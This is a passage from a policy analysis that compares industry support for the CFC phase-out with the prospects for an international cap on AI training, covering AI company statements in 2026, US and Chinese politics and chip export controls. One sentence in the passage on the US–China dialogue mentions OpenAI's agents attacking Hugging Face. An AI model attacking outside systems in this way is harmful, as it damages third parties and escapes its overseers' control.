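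The treaty had support within the government as well as from companies. In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that the freeze and the 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The extra 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared to be worth the cost. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he didn't have the answers, but within a week he had sided with the State Department and the EPA on every point in dispute.

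Reagan's instructions to his negotiators, issued by the White House (1987) on 25 June, made the cuts the default. Each would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse it. With 24 parties, opponents would need 16 votes to cancel a cut, so nine supporters could save it. A government that disliked the cuts therefore couldn't stop them by blocking a new decision. The final protocol used a similar rule for the second cut.

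Other parts of the instructions protected American companies. The negotiators were to seek a voting system that gave due weight to large producers and consumers. They were also to seek restrictions on CFC-related imports from countries that stayed out of the treaty. These restrictions made staying out less profitable, which reduced other states' power to undermine the treaty.

Protecting industry could also create new vetoes. Shortly before the ozone treaty was signed, the United States proposed that it take effect only after every country with at least 10% of world CFC production had ratified it. American officials wanted to keep foreign competitors from escaping the rules, but Japan and the Soviet Union could each have held up the treaty indefinitely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. New Zealand's chief delegate compared the idea to "basing votes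 at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". The governments settled on a weaker condition, eleven ratifications by countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, so a 10% share of production did not in itself give a country a veto.

### How governments tightened the treaty in London

In early March 1988 DuPont still maintained that the evidence didn't call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

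Hoechst, the largest German producer, followed in December and later set itself a deadline of 1995. CFCs made up about 0.5% of its sales. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community for an early phase-out, against resistance from Britain and France. By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, both the Community and the United States favoured ending CFC production, but the Community proposed 1997 and the United States 2000. DuPont doubted that a complete phase-out by 1997 was possible, and the parties chose 2000.

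The parties could set that date through the protocol's adjustment rule, but they needed an amendment to add new chemicals and to create a fund for developing countries. The United States nearly caused the talks to fail over the fund. On 9 May it had announced its opposition, although its contribution would be only $25 million to $75 million over three years, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking*. The head of the UN's environment programme warned that this opposition could unravel the treaty. China and India had not joined, and their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere.

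The United States reversed its position on 15 June. Aides to President Bush gave two main reasons, according to a Los Angeles Times report from that July quoted by the Washington Monthly (2015). Chemical company executives had urged him to support the fund because countries such as India would use the money to buy new American products. Secretary of State James Baker had also warned that the refusal was damaging relations with European allies. The companies' profits from substitutes gave the government a reason to drop its de facto veto, although intense lobbying by Congress, the UN and Margaret Thatcher might have been enough without that incentive.

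The London agreement required rich countries to cut the main CFCs by 20% in 1993, 50% in 1995 and 85% in 1997, and to end them in 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that the fund would receive up to $240 million over its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. India's environment minister said she would urge her government to join, a day after China made a similar announcement. Thirteen countries, including West Germany and Canada, promised to end CFCs by 1997, three years before the agreement required.

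### Did the split in the industry make the difference?

Falkner argues that companies' decisions about technology did more than any political or scientific development to make a full phase-out of CFCs seem possible. Once DuPont had said it would stop making CFCs, it was hard for other producers to claim that stopping was impossible. Governments also relied on industry experts, who sat on the UN panel that judged which cuts were feasible. In 1989 the panel concluded that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000.

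New science is the obvious rival explanation, and it can explain why DuPont reversed its position in March 1988, within days of the NASA report. But it doesn't explain why DuPont moved before its customers did. Most companies that used CFCs read the same report and went on defending the weaker Montreal limits.

The threat of domestic regulation helps explain DuPont's first change of position, in 1986. Its environmental manager thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and the spray-can ban had shown the company what it could lose if the United States regulated alone. Yet DuPont had responded to the EPA's 1980 proposal by fighting regulation. The threat was more believable by 1986 because the ozone hole had alarmed the public, so this explanation depends partly on the science.

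The treatment of different chemicals gives a better test of the industry's influence:

| Chemicals | What companies did | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | DuPont and Hoechst promised to stop making them | Phase-out by 2000, agreed in 1990 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | Producers fought controls, but electronics companies were replacing it | Cut of 70% by 2000 and phase-out by 2005, agreed in 1990 |
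| HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone | Producers and refrigeration companies defended them | A voluntary end date in 1990 and a binding phase-out only in 1992, with some use allowed until 2030 |

Governments restricted chemicals fastest where a major producer had given up or customers had found an alternative. Where producers and customers both wanted to keep a chemical, it stayed in use much longer. Producers of methyl chloroform opposed controls and lost. Their customers had begun to change how they cleaned circuit boards, which made the producers' warnings less convincing. Industry's position may not explain all of the difference between chemicals, though, because HCFCs harm the ozone layer less than CFCs do, which gave governments a scientific reason to be more lenient with them.

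Companies also affected how well the rules worked in practice. Electronics manufacturers had once described the solvent CFC-113 as essential, but world consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, faster than governments had expected. American carmakers were slower. In 1993, with 140 million cars still needing CFCs for their air conditioning, the US government asked DuPont to keep making the chemicals for an extra year.

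DuPont's support probably made the treaty stricter and brought the phase-out forward. Maxwell and Briscoe consider political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all necessary, and don't credit the company alone. The split in the industry mainly affected which chemicals governments restricted and how quickly. Science and the threat of regulation did more to cause the split.

### What AI companies know and what they could lose

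Governments depend heavily on companies for information about frontier AI. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the companies building new models hold most of the knowledge about their strengths and weaknesses. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

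Developers have considerable influence over any training limit. If they told Congress that inspectors couldn't count computing power without exposing trade secrets, few officials could check the claim. If a developer showed that inspections worked in its own data centres, a government that wanted to block the limit would lose a useful argument. Developers could also undermine a limit after governments adopted it, for example by reporting one large training run as several small ones.

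A training cap offers AI companies much less than the CFC phase-out offered DuPont. DuPont could sell a more expensive replacement, and CFCs were a small part of its business. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from the kind of model that a cap would restrict. In the earlier example, a company that expected to earn only 5 under a global cap should support it only if it thought the chance of equally strict rules at home was above 83%. If it expected to earn 9 under a global testing rule, it should support that rule as long as it thought the chance was above 17%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why a company might sincerely support international testing and still oppose a cap.

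A leading developer might gain from a cap that stopped its rivals from catching up, or from a rule that small companies couldn't afford to follow, but companies that sell chips would lose sales. Governments that want a limit could look for divisions like these, as they did among the users and makers of CFCs.

In China, companies are less likely to act as an independent check. Segal writes that the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and directs private companies towards its goals, even where their interests differ. Chinese developers may still share their views with officials in private, but other governments can't count on them to oppose Beijing openly.

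### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Company leaders and staff called for international cooperation several times in 2026, but the proposals were very different:

| Occasion | What they supported |
|---|---|
| G7 lunch at Évian, June | A US-led coalition without China |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary |
| Amodei's essay, September | Outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination and global cooperation |
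| Security Council meeting, September | International cooperation on risks |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditors |

At a closed lunch on 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed cooperation, excluding China, on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and other critical components. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes this to an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role.

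Such a coalition would do little to weaken the American veto and might strengthen it, because members would depend on American companies for models and chips. It also couldn't establish a worldwide training cap, since China wouldn't be obliged to follow one. The coalition could still be useful for sharing warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which were among the risks Amodei raised.

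The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July, came closer to addressing limits. In it, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter initially had 1,134 signatures (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total soon passed 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

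The letter asked for the means to slow down without committing anyone to use them. It still matters because one of the strongest objections to a cap is that nobody could verify it, and the people best placed to solve that problem were offering to help. If they succeeded, a government that opposed a cap would have to argue against it on other grounds.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and called for industry coordination and global cooperation. Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV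 Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so there was disagreement within Meta as well as between companies.

This split resembles the one among CFC producers, but so far it is much shallower. DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business by a set date, whereas Amodei's commitment lets outsiders see what Anthropic is doing but does not limit what it may train. Companies may need the government's help to go further, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could violate American antitrust law.

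Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September. They warned against letting any one actor dominate AI and urged governments to cooperate on its risks, A News reported. At the same meeting the US government rejected global governance of AI. The companies' support for cooperation evidently hadn't changed the government's position, although they had asked for it in general terms, which the government could claim to be offering already.

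Six days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains. American officials can now cite the accord to argue that an international rule is unnecessary. If its auditors get real access to training runs, they could also gain experience that a later agreement would need.

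None of these proposals commits a company to a binding global treaty. Support for domestic safety laws is more common. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's law on frontier developers in 2025. But a company can want strong national rules and still oppose giving an international body power over its training runs. It might also support a treaty only if China joined, which would let it sound favourable while the treaty remained unlikely.

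### Money in American elections

Companies and investors were also paying to elect politicians with opposing views on AI. The largest group, Leading the Future, wants light national rules in place of separate state laws, and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026 Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

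These early figures total $190 million for lighter regulation and $20 million for the other side. They leave out later donations and any other donors to Public First Action, so they are a poor guide to total spending. Meta's money also went to state races, which have no direct effect on the Senate.

The Senate's rules favour opponents of a treaty. Since 34 senators can block one, supporters need about twice as many votes as opponents, and would have to spend about twice as much if each vote cost the same to win. Supporters also have to keep their majority together for every later amendment that requires Senate approval.

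The money was meant to influence domestic regulation, and a senator who opposes state AI laws wouldn't necessarily vote against a treaty with China. But many of the arguments against the two are the same, particularly the claim that limits would make the United States lose its lead. A senator who won with help from Leading the Future would have good reason to expect its opposition after voting for a training cap.

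### A European code that American companies signed

Companies have sometimes accepted foreign rules against their own government's wishes. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The US mission to the EU had objected to the draft that April. Most of the large American developers signed anyway:

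| Decision in 2025 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, among others |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Did not sign | Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba |

The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to explain how they assess and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

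The signatures are good evidence that the US government can't always keep foreign rules from reaching American companies. But refusing to sign wouldn't have freed the companies from European law. The Act also binds Meta, which didn't sign, if it offers models in the EU, and Meta has to show its compliance another way. The companies that signed were choosing how to comply in a valuable market, rather than accepting a limit they could have avoided.

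The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. MIRI's draft treaty would instead ban training runs even a tenth of that size. A developer can follow the European code and still train a larger model every year, so signing it doesn't show whether the developer would accept a cap.

If American developers already tested their models to European standards, they might want other countries to adopt the same standards so that their competitors faced the same costs. DuPont had a similar interest after the American spray-can ban. If the United States then refused to join a testing agreement, the refusal would matter less in practice, and the companies might lobby against it.

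The US government can still prevent its companies from selling abroad, even if they agree to every test a foreign regulator requires. In June 2026, days before the Évian lunch, it forced Anthropic to shut off international access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable, citing national security, according to PYMNTS. Washington can also punish a company that defies it in other ways. Segal writes that, after a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its models in operations in Iran.

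## Divisions over AI rules inside the United States and China

While the US government was restricting Anthropic in 2026, some of its own offices were working with the company. A Commerce Department office had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, and the Energy Department had been checking since 2024 whether they could help with nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both Washington and Beijing, most officials with power over frontier models can't test them, while most of those who understand the models have no say over them.

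### Who decides in Washington

The president decides whether to negotiate, sign or object to an AI agreement, but he depends on several departments for advice and often on Congress for approval:

| Body | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Negotiate, sign, object or withdraw | The Senate's consent for a treaty, and often a law to enforce it |
| Treasury Department | Run the talks with China, under Secretary Scott Bessent | A large staff for AI |
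| State Department | Draft agreements and send delegations | Staff who test frontier models |
| Commerce Department | Restrict exports, and test models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Power to license models at home |
| National Security Agency | Assess cyber risks, and warn that inspections would expose secrets | A natural role in diplomacy |
| Senate | Refuse consent to a treaty | Power to open talks or lodge an objection |
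| House of Representatives | Refuse laws and money | A vote on treaties |
| The fifty states | Regulate developers | Power to join a treaty |

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left open which department is in charge of frontier AI. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

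CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government. In April the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect, according to Asia Society.

Under tacit acceptance, disagreements between agencies could make the United States miss the deadline for objecting to a change. CAISI might be the only office able to judge a new way of counting computing power, but it couldn't send an objection itself. The National Security Agency might worry about inspectors, the Commerce Department about chip exports, and the Treasury about its talks with China.

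### State laws and the attempts to override them

The most visible American dispute over AI rules is about whether states may write them. An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois regulates particular uses of AI, including discrimination in hiring and chatbots offered as therapists. None of these laws limits how much computing power a developer may use for training.

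Republican leaders in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how far senators agreed, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it only after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed. Still, Republican senators and governors had helped defeat a measure that the White House and much of the industry wanted.

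Supporters of a national rule soon tried again. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described a new Republican attempt that November, which also failed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) cover most of the later steps:

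| Date | Step | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | A Justice Department task force challenges them in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws lose some broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None unless Congress acts |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft bill from a House Democrat and a House Republican | Would override some for three years |
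| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a policy statement | Would treat those that conflict with federal rules as already overridden |
| 23 July 2026 | The same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would stop states adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| 19 November 2026 | The Democrat, Lori Trahan, outlines a rewrite | Would let stricter ones survive |

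The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Even if Congress passed it, the United States would be very far from accepting a cap like MIRI's.

The states want to keep their power to regulate AI at home, but they aren't asking for a say in foreign policy. On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association said Washington should oversee national and international risks and leave the states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Similarly, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes broad limits on state AI laws but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead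 on AI Regulation* (2026). A senator could side with the states on this and still vote either way on a treaty.

### Why California can regulate a developer but can't ratify a treaty

US states can generally regulate business within their borders, so California can demand safety reports from a company that operates there. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and they need Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign governments. Only the federal government can ratify an AI treaty or vote on an amendment to it.

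States can cooperate with foreign governments in looser ways. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014, with each government keeping its own rules. The first Trump administration sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the arrangement was neither a treaty nor an agreement that needed Congress's consent. But courts can block state laws that interfere with federal foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions.

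If other governments adopted a treaty requiring developers to report AI accidents and the United States refused to join, California could reduce the damage by requiring similar reports from the developers based there. But California couldn't promise the treaty's members that the reports would continue, because Congress could override the state law at any time. A federal government that disliked the treaty would have another reason to want power over state AI laws, since those laws could weaken the effect of its refusal.

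State laws would be a weaker substitute for an American signature on a training cap. A developer could move its largest training runs from California to a data centre in Texas. If California tried to punish the company for training runs there, the company would probably challenge the law as an unconstitutional attempt to regulate business in another state.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

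Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the margins as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new members take their seats in January 2027. If every member votes and the Democrats stay together, they will need this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
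|---|---|---|
| Block a treaty in the Senate | 34 | None |
| End debate on an ordinary Senate bill | 60 | 4 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a presidential veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a presidential veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

Democrats will be able to reject a treaty that Trump negotiates, but they can't make him negotiate one. The 44 Republican senators can also block a treaty with ten votes to spare. Domestic AI laws are more likely to pass than before, although Trump told reporters the day after the election that he has "the power of the veto", according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*.

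Several people who had written state AI laws ran for Congress. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules, won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, which wants lighter ones. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate means little.

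In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Fifty-six percent said AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice of candidate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The second question combines two issues that voters may see differently. Someone angry about a data centre near their home might have no opinion about frontier models. The Tribune attributes the Democratic victory mainly to high prices and the war with Iran. Exit polls also cover only people who voted.

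Neither result measures support for international limits. A voter who expects AI to do harm might want a treaty with China, or might want the United States to stay ahead so that China can't use AI against it. Pollsters could measure that support by describing a specific agreement, such as a training cap binding both countries, and asking whether people would still support it if inspectors had to visit American data centres.

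Voters in 43 cities backed restrictions on data centres, according to NDTV Profit. These votes may delay frontier training in the United States without stopping it, because developers can usually build elsewhere.

The winning Democrats disagree on what to do next. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, called protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, stressed American innovation and competitiveness.

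Democrats are also competing for control of the issue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, hadn't ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers, according to Lau and colleagues. Two Democrats and a Republican lead a new House group on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

Chip sales to China had already prompted inquiries. House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Congress can embarrass the administration this way, but its investigations don't change how the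 United States votes at the UN.

### Who holds power over AI in China

China also divides responsibility for AI among many bodies:

| Body | Authority | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Clears public AI services for release, and controls online content | Works with outside technical bodies on security assessments |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Has affiliated research institutes |
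| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and investment in data centres | Limited, since it is mainly a planning agency |
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in talks | Depends on outside experts |
| Police and state security ministries | Cybercrime, intelligence and domestic security | Strong on cybersecurity |
| Armed forces | Military uses of AI | Have their own teams tracking commercial advances |
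| Research institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory | No formal authority | Some evaluate frontier models |

The Cyberspace Administration has more power over AI releases than any American agency normally does, because public chatbots and similar services need its clearance. But its work is closely tied to censorship, and Asia Society finds no Chinese body that combines broad authority with specialist knowledge of frontier risks. The nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented in February 2025. It is a network of institutes rather than a government agency, and it doesn't test models itself.

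Responsibility for China's AI diplomacy is also divided. Five national ministries organised the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai with the city government. For the Asia-Pacific meetings that followed, the industry ministry was to host the ministers, the Cyberspace Administration a forum on AI, and the National Data Administration a round table on data, according to Tanner and colleagues. The foreign ministry may lead China's delegation to AI talks, but it can't order the others to carry out what it agrees to.

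Asia Society argues that President Xi has deliberately spread responsibility for AI among his senior colleagues. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has influence over internet regulation and national security. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, and another vice premier, He Lifeng, runs the trade negotiations with the United States. A Chinese ministry could delay a proposal or withhold information, but it would have much more trouble blocking an agreement that Xi wanted than 34 American senators would.

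Local officials could still undermine an agreement after Beijing signed it. During the campaign against smog in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported pollution to protect their factories until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials who were proud of their city's AI developer might be equally reluctant to report an illegal training run.

Outsiders know much more about these bodies' formal duties than about their opinions. The party doesn't publish minutes of its leaders' discussions, so it is unclear whose assessments of frontier AI reach Xi or whether the armed forces would oppose a training cap. The foreign ministry publicly supports UN governance, but the armed forces and the planners may not.

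### Has division changed what either government does abroad?

American conduct has changed most clearly when a different party won the White House. For example, the Biden administration endorsed the 2024 summit declaration on military AI, and the Trump administration refused to sign the next one.

Biden's government also held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under Trump. Asia Society blames this mainly on the delegations, who were generalists without technical staff or authority over frontier models. Trump's different view of AI governance seems at least as good an explanation. In either case, other governments have reason to doubt that an American commitment will outlast the president who made it.

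We can learn little from this about a government that is divided when it makes a decision. The best candidate for such a case is the new US–China dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed to begin it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement.

By November the American side was much more forthcoming. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after another summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further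 than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but his description in a television interview is not an agreed text.

The choice of department may have mattered. The dialogue grew out of trade talks that Trump had assigned to Bessent. According to Asia Society, neither Michael Kratsios of the White House science office nor Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica at the State Department, appeared to have put much effort into the governance of frontier models. A dialogue under either of them might have been narrower.

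But the evidence that division at home caused the dialogue is weak. Trump chose Bessent and made the agreement himself, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and almost six months before the elections. The elections don't seem to have changed his approach either, as Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai said after the November summit in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which likes to present relations as steady, and only sixteen days had passed since the vote, but nothing Trump did at the summit contradicts Wu.

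The American position at the UN barely changed between the Global Dialogue in July 2026 and the October vote on autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, US states were passing AI laws, hundreds of AI company employees were asking for the means to slow development, and voters were growing more worried about AI. If domestic pressure was going to soften that position, it should have had some effect by the autumn.

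Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council two days before Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel. One explanation is that Trump accepts talks with China that don't restrict American developers, and rejects international bodies that might. In September, he agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that the White House science office and the Treasury were pursuing different policies.

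Disagreement in Washington has had a clearer effect on chip exports. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips through data centres in other countries. Members of both parties were demanding tighter controls. Trump had put off tougher limits, telling reporters that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

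The split over chip sales to China differs from the split over AI talks. An official can want to talk to China about AI accidents and also want to keep the best chips away from it. Bessent, who leads the dialogue with China, had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict Nvidia's sales.

Chinese officials seem to have noticed the split and tried to use it. They believed that divisions within the administration were driving the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" and said China needed to negotiate with the friendlier members of his team. That approach resembles the alliances between parts of different governments that Putnam described. Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen, but the rule took effect the day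 they met.

Export controls affect what Washington could offer in an international AI agreement. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced American chips to China. If China would accept a training cap only if it could buy those chips, passing the bill would rule out that deal without Congress ever voting on a cap. If Congress only threatened to pass it, Trump could use the threat to ask for better terms.

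There is much less evidence about China. It has signed general declarations on AI but not the ones on military uses. That record could reflect a disagreement between diplomats who want support from developing countries and generals who don't want to rule out military uses. It could equally reflect a united leadership that wants credit for supporting AI rules without accepting limits on its weapons.

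China's choice of delegates to the new dialogue may show more about how it will approach the talks. In 2024 its delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. His presence would suggest that Beijing wants a technical discussion, but China could not promise much unless officials with authority over Chinese developers also took part.

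## Allied states and agreements made without the leading state

The American chip restrictions also depend on other governments. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the chips or supply the machines and materials for making them. If those companies sold freely to China, an American ban would mostly cost American firms their sales there.

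A leading state that wants to block an AI agreement needs help from its allies. The United States has one vote in 193 at the UN General Assembly, so it can defeat a resolution only if many others vote with it. It also needs its allies to stay out of agreements it has rejected, because they would bring wealth, large markets and experienced regulators. Without them, an agreement may be as weak as the Law of the Sea Convention was before 1994, when few of its members could pay for a seabed authority.

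### Who controls the chokepoints in chip-making

A chokepoint is a step in the AI supply chain with so few suppliers that their home states can withhold it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each nuclear product that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59.

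| State | What its companies supply | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | No other company sells them |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make most leading AI chips | Samsung and Intel, in part |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Micron, an American company |
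| Japan | Most light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips, and several specialised machines | A few smaller suppliers elsewhere |
| United States | Chip designs, design software and many factory machines | Few companies at the most advanced level |

The Dutch government could stop all sales of new EUV machines by itself. South Korea has less control over memory chips, because Micron would keep selling them, although it couldn't quickly replace the output of the two larger Korean producers.

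These states also depend on one another. ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, so the US government could stop ASML from building them. TSMC needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. Any of these governments could disrupt the whole chain, but doing so would hurt its own companies.

### How far allies have said no to Washington

The main American legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. In May 2020 the United States used it against the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei that September, although Taiwan's government had not banned the sales. Taiwan added Huawei to its export control list only in 2025.

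The Netherlands and Japan have had more room to negotiate:

| American request | What the allies did |
|---|---|
| Keep EUV machines out of China (2018–2019) | The Dutch government had licensed a sale, but let the licence lapse |
| Match the American controls of October 2022 on chip-making machines | Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September |
| Restrict two older ASML models (October 2023) | Washington first restricted them under its own law, and the Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024 |
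| Stop servicing machines already in China (2024) | The Dutch government said it would weigh ASML's economic interests, and did not impose a general ban that year |

Japan took about nine months to match the October 2022 controls, and the Netherlands took about eleven. Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because ASML was filling old orders for models the new controls didn't cover.

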